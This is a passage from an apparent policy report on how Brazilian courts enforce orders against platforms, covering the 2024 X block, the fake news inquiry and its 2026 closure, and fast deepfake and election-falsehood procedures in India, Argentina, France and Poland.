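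Congress could have stopped the decree, because the Constitution lets it suspend executive rules that exceed the president's powers. In July, opposition leaders in the Senate asked for an urgent vote to suspend it, citing free expression and the approaching election (Macia (2026), in *Oposição pede urgência para derrubar decreto de Lula contra big techs*). The decrees took effect that month without a decision by Congress, according to Correio do Povo's *Sem decisão pelo Congresso, decretos que elevam responsabilidades de big techs*. On 12 August, Amin was still asking for a vote on his own proposal and several others.

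The ANPD began to use its new role during the campaign. Panho (2026) reported in *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* that in August, after suspending live streams on Discord, the agency prepared to check whether other platforms and AI tools were following the Marco Civil rules. On 5 October, the day after the first round, Macia (2026) reported in *ANPD abre canal para denúncias contra redes sociais por descumprimento de decretos* that the agency had opened a channel for complaints about platforms. It planned to handle most complaints collectively. This suits a regulator that supervises systems, but it offers little to someone who needs one video removed that day.

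In an opinion column, *O Tecnobrega da regulação de plataformas*, Rená (2026) called the ANPD the best arbiter available for now, because he thought Congress was deliberately failing to act. But companies were unsure it would remain the only one. *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reported that by September a new Ministry of Justice initiative had made them fear that different parts of the government would compete to write the rules.

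By early December 2026, Congress had not replaced Article 19. That month the Chamber passed the competition bill that technology companies had been trying to delay and sent it to the Senate, but the bill would not change who is liable for a defamatory deepfake. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto impõe novas regras a plataformas digitais* (2026), it covers companies with annual revenue above R$50 billion worldwide or R$5 billion in Brazil, and restricts practices such as favouring their own services over competitors'.

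## Penalties for refusal, the block of X and inquiries led by one justice

A duty to remove deepfakes has little effect if platforms can ignore it without penalty. Most of the posts covered by the order of 21 October 2026 were still online after its deadline. Brazilian judges can respond to refusal by fining a company, freezing its bank accounts and finally blocking its service nationwide. In 2024 the Supreme Court (STF) used all three measures against X, formerly Twitter. That dispute concerned the accounts of people under criminal investigation, not AI-generated content, but a judge who wanted an AI company to obey would rely on the same measures.

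### From a daily fine to a national block

A judge normally starts with a daily fine, as in the Meta case. The total grows until the company complies, so disobeying should eventually cost more than obeying. This works only if the company cares about the money and the court can collect it.

A judge can collect a penalty by ordering banks to freeze the company's Brazilian accounts and hand over what it owes. This works only if the company has money in Brazil, for example from selling advertising there. A judge can also warn the company's local representative that they could be prosecuted for disobeying a court order. The representative is often an employee or an outside lawyer who cannot delete anything from the company's servers.

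As a last step, the judge notifies the telecoms regulator, Anatel, which tells internet providers to block the service. Moraes ordered Telegram blocked in March 2022 and withdrew the order two days later, after the company complied.

Brazilian internet providers usually have to block all of a social network or none of it. Because the traffic is encrypted, a provider can see that a customer is using X but not which profile the customer is reading. If X refuses to hide ten accounts, the provider cannot hide them either, so the judge has to choose between leaving them online and blocking all of X. Unlike a fine on the company that disobeyed, a block mostly hurts users who did nothing wrong.

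### Thirty-nine days without X

On 7 August 2024 Moraes gave X two hours to block several profiles whose owners he suspected of spreading disinformation and attacks on democracy. When X did not comply, he fined it R$50,000 a day (A Gazeta do Acre, 2024). The order was part of an investigation into people suspected of obstructing earlier inquiries into "digital militias", the Brazilian term for organised groups that attack institutions online.

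On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, dismissed the staff and withdrew its legal representative. X said Moraes had threatened to arrest the representative. This left the court with nobody in Brazil to notify or hold responsible.

Moraes froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company linked to X's owner, Elon Musk, reasoning that the two companies formed one economic group. On 28 August he gave X 24 hours to name a representative or face suspension. The court served the summons by posting it on X, which the bar association (OAB) called unprecedented, according to STF (2024), a court document on the association's later lawsuit. X repeated that it would not obey and expected to be blocked, according to a Folha de São Paulo headline collected in TRF1's *Clipping* (2024).

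On 30 August, Moraes ordered the "immediate, complete and full" suspension of X in Brazil until the company obeyed every court order, paid its fines and named a representative. Zanin (2024), the vote of one of the justices who reviewed the order, quotes these terms. Moraes relied on the Marco Civil and on the Civil Code's requirement that foreign companies operating in Brazil keep a representative there. Anatel had 24 hours to notify the operators and began the same day, Correio Braziliense (2024) reported. Users lost access on Saturday, 31 August.

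On Monday the First Panel, one of the Supreme Court's two five-member panels, unanimously confirmed the order in a special online session (Azedo, 2024, *Turma do Supremo endossa medidas contra Musk*). This review was faster than most people whose posts are deleted can expect. But Moraes, a member of the panel, voted on his own order, while Mendonça and Nunes Marques, who had often disagreed with him about online speech, belonged to the other panel.

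X refused to comply for about three weeks. In September a change to its network restored Brazilians' access for two days, and Moraes fined the company R$10 million, or R$5 million a day. That was a hundred times the daily rate he had set on 7 August. A Gazeta do Acre also lists a R$300,000 fine for the period without a representative. X then blocked the accounts and appointed a representative.

On 4 October X told the court it had paid R$28.6 million in fines. According to the news site Plantão 190, X had sent the money to an account at Caixa, a state bank, instead of the court's account at Banco do Brasil, and Moraes made it correct the payment before he lifted the suspension. He authorised X's return on 8 October, 39 days after the suspension. Candidates and voters were therefore without X for the first round of the municipal elections on 6 October, at least partly because of the misdirected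 payment.

### Starlink and the VPN fine

The suspension is easier to defend than the measures around it. X knew about the orders and could have appealed while obeying them, as companies ordinarily do. A country could barely enforce its laws online if its courts let a foreign company choose which orders to follow. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre a decisão do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (2024), a digital rights group's statement on the VPN fine, called the suspension adequate and proportionate because X had repeatedly disobeyed.

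Starlink had not disobeyed any order when Moraes froze its accounts, and it was a separate company from X, with other shareholders besides Musk. Article 50 of the Civil Code lets a judge make one company pay another's debts if someone has abused the separation between them, for example by mixing their assets, but belonging to the same economic group is not enough. The federal government's lawyers argued in September 2024 that X had misused its Brazilian company by withdrawing the representative to escape its obligations, according to Jornal Panorama Minas' *O parecer foi enviado ao Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF)*. That describes X's conduct fairly, but it doesn't explain why Starlink should have had to pay X's debts.

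The freeze worked in that it gave Musk a reason to settle. But foreign investors in Brazil also had cause to worry that a court might seize one company's money because of its owner's dispute with a judge over another company.

The most criticised part of the order concerned ordinary users. A virtual private network (VPN) can get around a national block by routing a person's traffic through another country. Moraes set a fine of R$50,000 a day for any person or company that used one to keep communicating on X. This was the daily amount he had first applied to X, and more than most Brazilians earn in a year. He also told Apple and Google to obstruct the X app and to remove VPN apps, which many companies and journalists use for security. A bar association document, OAB, records that he suspended this part of the order the same day.

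The bar association objected that a court cannot fine anyone without first letting them defend themselves, as Laboissière (2024) reported for Agência Brasil. This is a basic part of the right to be heard. The owner of a blocked profile is at least under investigation, but the fines could reach people with no connection to the case, such as a teacher in Curitiba who used a VPN to reach X.

Moraes narrowed the fine when he put the order before the panel. The wording quoted in STF (2024), another panel vote, covers only those who act "to defraud the judicial decision". Brasil de Fato reported that Luiz Fux agreed with the result but said the order should not apply indiscriminately to people who had taken no part in the case. Even under the narrower wording, the teacher could not tell whether reading a football journalist's posts through a VPN counted as fraud.

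The Novo party also sued, claiming that Moraes wanted to contain political groups opposed to him and that the block directly affected the municipal elections (STF, 2024). The effect on the campaign is much easier to see than the alleged motive. X was back online before the full Supreme Court had ruled on either lawsuit, so only five of the eleven justices voted on the block while it lasted.

### What a block would mean for a chatbot

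The X case showed AI companies with business in Brazil fairly clearly that Moraes would use the whole range of penalties and that the panel would back him. The 2025 thesis on liability extended the duty to keep a representative in Brazil to platforms generally. This duty helps judges because they can use fines to make a company with an office and a bank account obey, which leaves them with less need to block anything.

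If a small foreign voice-cloning company with no office in Brazil ignores an order to stop producing a candidate's voice, a judge has nobody to notify and no money to freeze, so the only remaining step is to block its site. This may be proportionate for a site that does little except clone voices. But if a general-purpose chatbot broke the rule against recommending candidates, a block would also cut off people who use it to write code or translate letters, and it might disable Brazilian products built on the same model.

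A block also doesn't affect AI models that people download and run on their own computers. No company has to keep those models running, so a court has no one to fine and no service to cut off. Penalties against companies therefore work best against large, well-known providers, which are probably the least likely to produce the worst fakes.

Fines have the opposite problem with the largest companies. A company that earns billions may treat a R$2 million fine for ignoring an order during the last four days of a campaign as a cost of doing business. A judge who wants obedience within hours has to threaten something the company fears more, and since the block of X in 2024, every platform knows that it could be blocked too. That threat may explain some compliance that no fine could have produced. It could also lead a company to obey an order that it has good reason to contest, and the user whose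 post disappears would never learn that the company had doubts.

### An inquiry without a complainant

The X orders came from a group of investigations that Moraes led. The oldest and best known is Inquiry 4781, which Brazilians call the "fake news inquiry". Dias Toffoli, then president of the Supreme Court, opened it on 14 March 2019 to investigate false news, slander and threats against the court, its members and their families. Prosecutors had not asked for it. Toffoli also picked Moraes to lead it, without the random draw the court normally uses to assign cases (Abrão, 2026, *STF arquiva inquérito das fake news após sete anos de polêmicas*).

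Toffoli relied on Article 43 of the court's internal rules, which lets its president open an inquiry into a crime committed on the court's premises. The rule makes sense for a fight inside the building, but applying it to a post written elsewhere requires treating the internet as part of the premises or holding that an attack on a justice takes place wherever the justice is. Defenders of the inquiry took roughly the second view.

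The day after the inquiry opened, federal prosecutors asked which concrete facts it concerned and why the Supreme Court had jurisdiction. Moraes answered with a definition of the subject that named no suspect or particular event. STF's *INQUÉRITO 4.781 DISTRITO FEDERAL* (2026), the decision that eventually closed the case, records the exchange. The definition covered false news, threats, leaks of confidential documents meant to insinuate wrongdoing by justices, and schemes to finance mass posting against the judiciary. In April 2019 the Prosecutor-General, Raquel Dodge, declared the inquiry closed, arguing that the court could not investigate on its own account, but Moraes continued it.

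That same month Moraes ordered the magazine Crusoé and the site O Antagonista to take down a report about Toffoli. The report cited a document from the construction company Odebrecht that referred to Toffoli as "the friend of my father's friend". Moraes called the report false, but the document existed, and he withdrew the order three days later after wide criticism. Toffoli had opened the inquiry and chosen its judge, and one of its first uses was to suppress an accurate report about him, which is a strong argument for an independent judge.

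### The 2020 ruling and its limits

The full Supreme Court upheld the inquiry in June 2020 by 10 votes to 1, with Fachin as rapporteur. The majority held that the court could defend itself when the bodies normally responsible did not act, but it required that prosecutors be able to follow the investigation and that defence lawyers have access to the evidence. It also limited the inquiry to real threats to the court's members and independence, and excluded journalism, as well as personal posts that were not part of a financed scheme of mass distribution.

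Marco Aurélio Mello, the only dissenter, objected that a court abandons the separation between accuser and judge when it opens an investigation, chooses the investigator and later judges the result. He called the investigation the "end-of-the-world inquiry" because nobody could say where it would stop.

By September 2026, the inquiry's file had 57 volumes, more than 100 attachments and over 1,300 electronic documents, according to the STF's closing decision. Moraes had used the inquiry to order searches, lift bank and tax secrecy, freeze assets, cancel passports and block social media accounts. In 2019, as recorded in the STF's *INQ 4781 / DF*, he gave the tax authority 48 hours to explain the criteria in an internal note. He also suspended tax audits that had reached people close to the court. In August 2021, at the electoral court's request, he began investigating Jair Bolsonaro, then president,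 for his attacks on the voting machines.

Some of these uses fit the conditions of 2020, since a president who tells millions of people that an election will be stolen does threaten the courts that run it. Others fit badly, such as the 2022 searches of eight businessmen that Abrão describes, which came after someone leaked their messages from a private WhatsApp group. The messages may have justified some kind of investigation, but a private chat is far from mass distribution.

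### Sealed orders

Moraes kept the inquiry and many of its orders secret. Platforms received letters that listed accounts to block and set a deadline, often without giving reasons, and the accounts' owners found their profiles gone. The procedure for an electoral takedown is better because the defendant receives the complaint and can read the file.

The court maintained that each letter was based on a reasoned decision and that those affected could see it. Lawyers for people under investigation had complained for years that they lacked full access. *Fachin intervém na crise interna do STF e enfraquece Moraes* (Ramalho, Silva and Curvello, 2026) quotes a September 2026 interview in which the prosecutor and law professor Cesar Dario Mariano said that people had a right to know that the court had investigated them and what it had found.

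Secrecy is justified early in a criminal case because a suspect who knows about a search can destroy the evidence. That reason does not apply to blocking a public account, since the owner notices within minutes and the posts are already public. A judge could keep the rest of the file sealed and still give the owner a page explaining which posts were unlawful.

### Victim, investigator and judge

In an ordinary Brazilian case, police investigate, prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and a judge authorises searches and decides the outcome. Critics say Moraes combined these roles in cases where he was also a target of the conduct under investigation, and they are partly right. He directed the police, sometimes acted without first notifying prosecutors, and authorised the measures himself. But prosecutors brought the charges in the later criminal cases, and panels or the full court voted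 on the convictions.

The complaint is strongest in the trial over the plot to keep Jair Bolsonaro in power after his defeat in 2022. According to the Federal Police, one version of the plan included killing Moraes, who was the rapporteur in the case. In December 2024 the court refused by 9 votes to 1, with Mendonça dissenting, to remove him. The majority reasoned that the victim of a crime against democracy is society as a whole, not an individual judge. That fits the statute's definition of the crime, but it is a strange answer to give a defendant whose judge is named in the murder plan.

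A better argument from Moraes's defenders is that suspects must not be able to choose their judge by making threats. If insulting or threatening a justice were enough to disqualify that justice, anyone could disqualify the whole court. Article 256 of the Code of Criminal Procedure therefore bars a party from creating grounds for disqualification by insulting the judge. This argument justifies keeping the case in the Supreme Court, or even letting a threatened justice take part, but not giving one hand-picked justice every such case for seven years. A random draw among the other justices would have protected the court just as well.

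They also argue that nobody else would have acted. Augusto Aras, whom Jair Bolsonaro appointed Prosecutor-General in September 2019, was widely criticised for failing to pursue the president and his supporters. The argument explains much of what happened from 2020 to 2022 but little about how the inquiry began. Toffoli opened it six months before Aras took office. Dodge's office responded within a day, and she thought the inquiry was unlawful.

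On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court. Many Brazilians saw this as proof that the threats had been real and that Moraes had rightly taken them seriously when others had not. The attack does show that the danger existed, but nearly four years of blocked accounts had not prevented it, although nobody can know what would have happened without them. It also came too late to provide a legal basis for an inquiry that began in 2019. Police and prosecutors investigated the attack in separate cases, with named suspects and a specific event, which is how such an investigation should work.

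### How the inquiry ended

The inquiry ended because Moraes used it against a colleague, Mendonça. In 2026 Mendonça was handling cases about Banco Master, Daniel Vorcaro's failed bank, and about fraud in the social security system. Unsigned Federal Police intelligence reports criticised how he ran them. Moraes used the reports to request an investigation of Mendonça within the fake news inquiry, according to Ramalho and colleagues, and Fachin removed the request from that inquiry.

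On 8 September Mendonça suspended the head of the Federal Police over the reports, and Flávio Dino reinstated him the next day. Letting justices issue orders alone makes such conflicts more likely. Fachin, as the court's president, suspended both decisions and took the inquiry from Moraes. He wrote that it was serious for justices' decisions to be "challenged horizontally", meaning by other individual justices.

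On 15 September the full court met to consider whether to investigate Moraes over his relationship with Vorcaro. Terra's *Veja como foi sessão de julgamento no STF sobre futuro de Moraes* (2026) described shouting matches and confusion over procedure. The justices got no further than debating whether to hear the cases against Moraes and Mendonça together. Moraes himself voted on that point, as Pires (2026) explains in *Por que Moraes votou no processo que discute se ele próprio será investigado?*. Dino then asked for more time, which can suspend a judgment for up to 90 days, according to Verenicz's *Quando o STF retomará o julgamento de Alexandre de Moraes?* (2026). Although the vote was only procedural, letting a judge help decide how his own case will proceed is hard to reconcile with any ordinary idea of impartiality.

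Fachin and Moraes closed several linked investigations in October. One concerned another son of the former president, Eduardo Bolsonaro, whom the court had already convicted of coercion (Martínez, 2026, *Brazil Court Chief Closes 3 Fake News Probes*). Others concerned the former deputy Daniel Silveira and the podcaster known as Monark (Maia, 2026, *Fachin e Moraes arquivam mais 5 investigações*).

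On 9 November Fachin closed the inquiry itself at the request of prosecutors, who said that it had exhausted its specific purpose. According to Ramalho (2026), in *Fachin arquiva inquérito das fake news*, he wrote that it had become a generic "matrix" for hundreds of other investigations and that a court cannot keep a case open to absorb future, uncertain facts. In 2020 he had led the majority that upheld the inquiry. The two positions are consistent, since one can think both that a court may defend itself in an emergency and that an emergency does not last seven years. But the features he criticised in 2026 were visible from the start, in the definition that Moraes gave prosecutors in March 2019.

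The inquiry's closure did not automatically end the linked investigations, and the evidence remains valid unless a defendant proves specific harm from an irregularity. Fachin ordered a review of 104 linked procedures, each of which may continue, close or go to another court (Fontes (2026), in *Fim do inquérito das fake news não encerra investigações no STF*). Many will probably go to first-instance judges, because most of the people under investigation hold no office that would put their cases before the Supreme Court. Fachin also ordered the files opened once staff have separated out bank records and other private data. Outsiders may then be able to assess the reasons for the sealed orders for the first time.

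Officials who unjustifiably prolong an investigation to someone's detriment can face punishment under Brazil's law on abuse of authority, but only if they meant to cause harm or acted on a whim. Ramalho's experts thought compensation claims against the state were also possible. *Sem inquérito das fake news, Moraes continua com casos do 8 de janeiro* (Maia, 2026) reported in September that Moraes had kept the cases on 8 January and the digital militias. On 4 December he was still setting limits for the other branches of government, holding that even a partial pardon for those involved in the coup attempt would be unconstitutional (InfoMoney, *Moraes diz que eventuais decretos de anistia sobre 8 de Janeiro são inconstitucionais*, 2026).

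### Legal criticism and political pressure

Critics of Moraes include Brazilian lawyers who want the court to follow its own rules and foreign politicians who did not want Jair Bolsonaro tried. Because the two groups often cite the same facts, it helps to ask what would have satisfied each critic.

The bar association wanted the court to hear people before fining them, and Fux wanted the VPN fine limited to parties to the case. A change in procedure would have met both objections. Pedro Vaca, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' special rapporteur for freedom of expression, made a similar kind of criticism. He visited Brazil in February 2025 and met justices, including Moraes, as well as people who accused the court of censorship. His office's report credited Brazil's institutions with resisting a real attack on democracy, but warned about the concentration of power and the risk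 that exceptional measures would become permanent. Fachin gave similar reasons for closing the inquiry.

In April 2024 the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee published a staff report with sealed Brazilian orders that it had obtained from X by subpoena. The documents were genuine and gave the public its first good look at how the orders worked. The Supreme Court replied that they were mostly letters sent to platforms, not the reasoned decisions. The reply is fair but incomplete. Without the decisions, the committee could not judge whether the court's reasons were adequate, but neither could the platforms or the public, because the court had sealed the decisions. The report's title also attacked the Biden administration's silence, so the majority plainly had a domestic audience in mind.

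Rumble, a US video platform, raised a narrower and more serious legal question when it and Trump Media, Donald Trump's social media company, sued Moraes in a Florida federal court in February 2025. They challenged his orders to block the accounts of Allan dos Santos, a Bolsonaro supporter living in the United States, arguing that a Brazilian judge could not decide what Americans may see on an American site. The US judge refused an urgent order because nobody had served the Brazilian orders through the proper treaty channels or tried to enforce them in the United States, so the companies did not yet need protection. Moraes blocked Rumble in Brazil that same month for failing to appoint a representative. The objection to worldwide removal is sound, because a judge in Brasília can protect Brazilian voters by making a post unavailable in Brazil.

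The US sanctions on Moraes were political pressure. In July 2025 the Trump administration revoked his visa and then sanctioned him under the Global Magnitsky programme, which the United States uses against people it accuses of serious human rights abuses or corruption. The sanctions froze any assets he had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with him. The administration cited censorship and arbitrary detention, but Trump had also announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods that month and openly linked it to Jair Bolsonaro's trial. In September the administration sanctioned Moraes's wife too.

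The United States lifted the sanctions on both in December 2025, after the court had convicted Jair Bolsonaro. Moraes was still leading the inquiry, which Fachin closed eleven months later. If the sanctions had been a response to sealed orders or the concentration of power, nothing had happened by December to justify lifting them.

The sanctions may even have made the legal problem worse. The United States punished Moraes partly at the urging of a defendant's son, which gave the judge one more personal reason to resent that family. Moraes also led the investigation of the son, Eduardo Bolsonaro, for seeking the sanctions. Brazilian lawyers who had criticised the inquiry for years now had to explain that they were not taking Washington's side. This does not weaken their objections, because whether an account holder should see the reasons for a block does not depend on who else objects to it.

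### Trust in the Supreme Court

Brazilians' confidence in the Supreme Court was at or near record lows in September 2026. Quaest found that 56% did not trust it, ten points more than in its earlier survey, while the share who trusted it strongly fell from 18% to 9% (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *Desconfiança com o STF cresce 10 pontos e alcança 56%*). AtlasIntel put trust at 34%, the lowest in its series (Grandi, 2026, *Pesquisa aponta que 6 em cada 10 brasileiros não confiam no STF*). Datafolha asked about the court's performance instead, and a record 47% rated it bad or terrible (Desideri, 2026, *STF bate recorde de reprovação*).

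The polls coincided with the public fight between Moraes and Mendonça and the scandal over Banco Master. Maffi (2026), in *Quaest mostra queda na confiança no STF em meio à crise*, connected the fall in confidence in the Supreme Court to that fight. Many respondents were probably reacting to reports about the scandal, so the polls are poor evidence of what people think about takedown orders or AI rules.

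Opinion also divides by party. In the Datafolha poll, 32% of Lula's voters rated the justices' work good or excellent, compared with 6% of Flávio Bolsonaro's, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Avaliação negativa do STF sobe para 47% e bate recorde* (2026). The gap is unsurprising, since the court convicted Flávio Bolsonaro's father. It is more surprising that about two thirds of Lula's voters, whose candidate the court supposedly favours, did not rate its work good or excellent.

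Low trust matters for deepfakes because most voters cannot examine a video that a judge removes as fake and have to take the judge's word for it. A voter who thinks the judges are partisan may conclude that the video was real and that they wanted to hide it. Low trust does not make an order unlawful, and a court that made only popular decisions could not protect minorities. The pollsters asked about the Supreme Court, not the electoral court, but three justices sit on both, and few voters are likely to distinguish between them.

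## Fast court procedures in other countries

Judges in many countries can act against false or fabricated content before a full trial. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counted 409 laws, policies and proposals on false or harmful online information worldwide by the end of 2025, 282 of them in force. Governments added 11 such measures in 2016 and 71 in 2025. Courts in India and Argentina have issued orders much like Brazil's. France, Poland and Germany have tried to fit a hearing or an appeal into a few days. In the United States, judges have mostly acted against the laws on deepfakes.

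### India: suing unnamed defendants

In September 2023 the Delhi High Court issued one of the first Indian injunctions against AI copies of a celebrity. The film actor Anil Kapoor had complained that sellers and websites were using his name, voice, face and catchphrase, partly through AI-altered images. Justice Prathiba Singh barred this use before hearing the defendants and extended the ban to anyone else who might do the same. She wrote that the law protects satire and criticism of famous people, but not content that tarnishes them or exploits their persona.

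Indian lawyers call an unknown defendant "John Doe" or "Ashok Kumar". Delhi's judges began allowing suits against such defendants in 2002, in a case against cable operators who were expected to pirate the football World Cup. In a deepfake case, the plaintiff lists the offending web addresses and adds the platforms as defendants, because they can remove the clips and identify the uploaders. One order of the Delhi High Court treats the platforms as "pro forma" defendants, so they receive directions but no summons. The plaintiff identifies the uploader later, from subscriber data that the platforms hand over, and until then nobody in the case has much reason to defend the clip.

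Platforms sometimes send lawyers, and other defendants may too. Lawyers for four of the defendants appeared on 27 March in the actor Mohanlal's suit in the Delhi High Court, *Mohanlal Viswanathan Nair versus John Doe/Ashok Kumar and Ors* (2026). By contrast, the court granted the businessman Aman Gupta an injunction without hearing the other side. New Kerala's *Delhi HC Orders Takedown of Deepfakes in Aman Gupta Personality Rights Case* reported that the judge considered the sexually explicit deepfakes urgent because of the harm to Gupta's reputation.

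In July 2024 the Bombay High Court went further in a case brought by the singer Arijit Singh. Some of the defendants offered software that could make any voice sound like his. Justice R. I. Chagla provisionally held that offering such a tool without Singh's consent violated his rights, so the injunction covered the software as well as particular clips. Brazil's electoral court pursued a similar aim through its agreement with ElevenLabs on "forbidden voices".

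The courts have since extended this protection beyond film stars. In January 2026 the Delhi court protected Akira Nandan, who was not a celebrity, because he had a "noticeable presence" in entertainment, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors*. Ten days earlier, in the Delhi High Court's *X And Anr vs John Doe And Ors* (2026), two online creators had sued anonymously over pornographic deepfakes. Ojha (2026) reported in *Delhi HC Grants Sweeping Injunction Against AI Generated Deepfake Pornography* that the court ordered takedowns, removal from search results, disclosure of subscriber details and government-led blocking. Politicians can use the same route. Akira Nandan's father, the actor Pawan Kalyan, went to the Delhi court in December 2025 while he was deputy chief minister of Andhra Pradesh.

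No Indian statute creates these "personality rights". Judges derived them from the right to privacy and the law against passing off goods as someone else's, so their authority can be questioned, as the Brazilian courts' can. But the Indian judges have stronger authority, because common-law courts have always developed private rights case by case, and an order that protects one actor's face does not impose duties on every platform in the country.

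### Uploads that do not exist yet

An injunction against unnamed people would achieve little if the plaintiff needed a new order for every copy. In a 2019 case about pirate websites, the Delhi court let the film company suing add mirror sites by applying to a court official instead of a judge. Deepfake orders have gone further. Scammers had made deepfakes of Ankur Warikoo, who teaches personal finance online. According to Supreme Today, a legal news site, the court gave the platforms 36 hours to disable the addresses he had listed and let him report any deepfakes found later directly to them.

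The decision on whether a new clip falls under an old order has thus moved from a judge to a court official, and then to the complainant and the platform. This works well for a scam that keeps reappearing under new addresses, but it is much riskier for a new clip that the judge has never seen, which could be a parody. A platform that doubts the complaint can refuse it and wait for the plaintiff to go back to court, but it gains little by doing so.

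Some plaintiffs still have to go back to court. The YouTuber Bhuvan Bam obtained an order in January 2026 but later filed a fresh application about deepfakes, and Justice Jyoti Singh ordered another takedown (Live Law, *Delhi High Court Orders Takedown Of Deepfake Content*, 2026). Going back was slower for Bam, but it meant that a judge looked at the new material.

To protect absent defendants, India's Code of Civil Procedure requires a judge who grants an injunction without notice to try to reach a final decision on the application within 30 days. The Delhi High Court (2025) order, which appears to be from the Warikoo case of late May 2025, sets the next hearing before a judge for 8 October, more than four months later. Defendants may ask the judge to lift the order sooner, but an anonymous uploader would have to come forward to do so.

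### India's three-hour limit

Since 20 February 2026, platforms in India have had three hours to remove unlawful content after receiving a court order or a written notice from an authorised government official. The previous limit was 36 hours, the same period the court gave in the Warikoo case. A platform that misses the deadline can lose its legal immunity for what its users post. The government made the change by amending its information technology rules, which also require labels on synthetic content and give platforms two hours to act on complaints about intimate images.

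India's limit is as short as the one in Brazil's order of 21 October, but it is the ordinary limit, whether the content is a forged withdrawal on the eve of an election or a disputed film review. In Brazil, a judge has to justify a deadline that short as an exception.

It also sets no deadline for a court to decide, and it does not require a court to be involved at all. Since November 2025 only fairly senior officials have been able to send these notices, and a more senior official reviews them each month. The rank requirement restrains junior police officers, but a monthly review is of little use to someone whose post is removed in the last week of a campaign.

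Indian judges have been stricter about letting the government decide what is true. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that let an official fact-checking unit mark posts about the central government's business as false. Abbas and colleagues cite India and Mongolia, where such measures were invalidated, as evidence that these powers can work very differently in practice than on paper. The three-hour rule avoids part of this problem because a notice must allege that content is unlawful, not merely false, but the same government can still both make the complaint and decide it.

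### The night before the vote in Buenos Aires

The Argentine case is the closest foreign parallel to a Brazilian election order. The fake video of Mauricio Macri spread on X the night before the city legislature's election of 18 May 2025, and it may have inspired Brazil's 72-hour blackout. Macri called the video crude and "an attempt at electoral fraud", according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls*.

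His party's alliance complained to the city's electoral tribunal at 10.57 p.m. on the 17th. In *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025), the Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires ordered X to delete the posts the alliance had identified, reportedly within two hours. The complaint and the order have registry numbers only 40 apart, which suggests that the judges decided very quickly. They almost certainly did not hear from the people who posted the video.

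This case was about as easy as an urgent deepfake case can be. The video announced that the candidate Silvia Lospennato had withdrawn, and election authorities know who is on the ballot. The tribunal could tell that the announcement was false without consulting a forensic expert or deciding what counts as satire, and deleting it did not deprive voters of any opinion. The order also covered only the posts in the complaint.

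The same kind of fake returned before the national election in October 2025. Chequeado (2025), an Argentine fact-checking organisation, described a video in which the candidate Jorge Taiana appeared to withdraw and his teeth changed from frame to frame. It found that the fakes typically announced changes to candidacies or endorsements and appeared hours before the vote. La Nación's *Mauricio Macri, otra vez víctima de un video electoral hecho con IA* (2025) reported on another video, which altered one of Macri's 2015 campaign advertisements so that he seemed to back a rival list. An endorsement is slightly harder to check than a withdrawal, but the person concerned can quickly deny it.

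### France's 48-hour judge

French legislators added a fast procedure to the Electoral Code before they needed it, through *LOI n° 2018-1202 du 22 décembre 2018* (Journal officiel, 2018). In roughly the three months before a national election, a prosecutor, candidate, party or anyone else with an interest can ask a judge in Paris to stop false claims from spreading online. The judge has 48 hours to decide, and an appeal court has another 48. The judge can order only measures that are necessary and proportionate. The procedure does not cover municipal elections.

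An application succeeds only if the claim is an inaccurate or misleading statement of fact that could distort the vote. Someone must also be spreading it deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means such as bots or paid promotion.

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, upheld the procedure on 20 December 2018 but narrowed it. According to CREOGN, the research centre of the gendarmerie's officer school, the law applies only when it is "manifest" that the information is inaccurate or misleading. The Council also required the risk to the vote to be manifest and excluded opinions, parody, partial inaccuracies and mere exaggeration. It applied the same conditions to presidential elections in a companion decision (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018).

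The first application failed in May 2019, nine days before the European elections. Two Communist politicians wanted Twitter to remove a post by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, who had written that demonstrators attacked a Paris hospital and assaulted its staff on 1 May. People had entered the hospital grounds, apparently to escape the police. The court found that the post was exaggerated but had some factual basis. There was also no evidence that anyone had spread it artificially, and the press had already given voters other accounts.

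The court was probably right. Journalists and opponents can answer a minister's exaggeration about a public event, and in this case they had. But the conditions would also exclude many serious deepfakes, because "artificial" refers to how a claim spreads rather than how it was made. Legislators were thinking of the bot networks of 2016 and 2017. If a real person posted a perfect clone of a candidate's voice and thousands of real supporters shared it, the French judge could do nothing under this procedure.

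### Poland's 24-hour court

Poland's procedure is faster and much broader. Under the Electoral Code of 2011, a candidate or election committee can complain that campaign material contains untrue information. A regional court must decide within 24 hours. It notifies the other side but may hear the case without them if they do not attend. The loser has 24 hours to appeal, and the appeal court has another 24 hours to rule. The courts can ban the material, order a correction or apology, and make the defendant pay up to 100,000 złoty to a charity.

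This procedure has existed in similar forms since the 1990s, which shows that a court can notify both sides and allow an appeal to other judges within about three days. But the European Court of Human Rights has found that rulings made under it violated freedom of expression, including in two cases about local elections.

In 1998, Zygmunt Kwiecień wrote an open letter to a local official, criticising his record and urging him not to stand again. Polish judges treated the letter as untrue information and ordered Kwiecień to apologise and pay money to charity. In *Kwiecień v. Poland* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a country may want to correct falsehoods before people vote, but warned that quick decisions must not unduly reduce the parties' procedural guarantees, especially those of defendants. It also found that the Polish judges had failed to distinguish facts from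 value judgments, which cannot be proved.

*Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019) concerned a candidate's booklet about how local officials had run the municipality. The Polish courts stopped him from distributing it and ordered a correction, an apology and a payment to charity. Nearly thirteen years after the election, the European Court of Human Rights objected that the Polish courts had labelled his statements lies almost at once, without properly examining whether he had a factual basis for them. It agreed that states should fight false information about candidates, but thought these penalties could discourage people from criticising local politicians at all.

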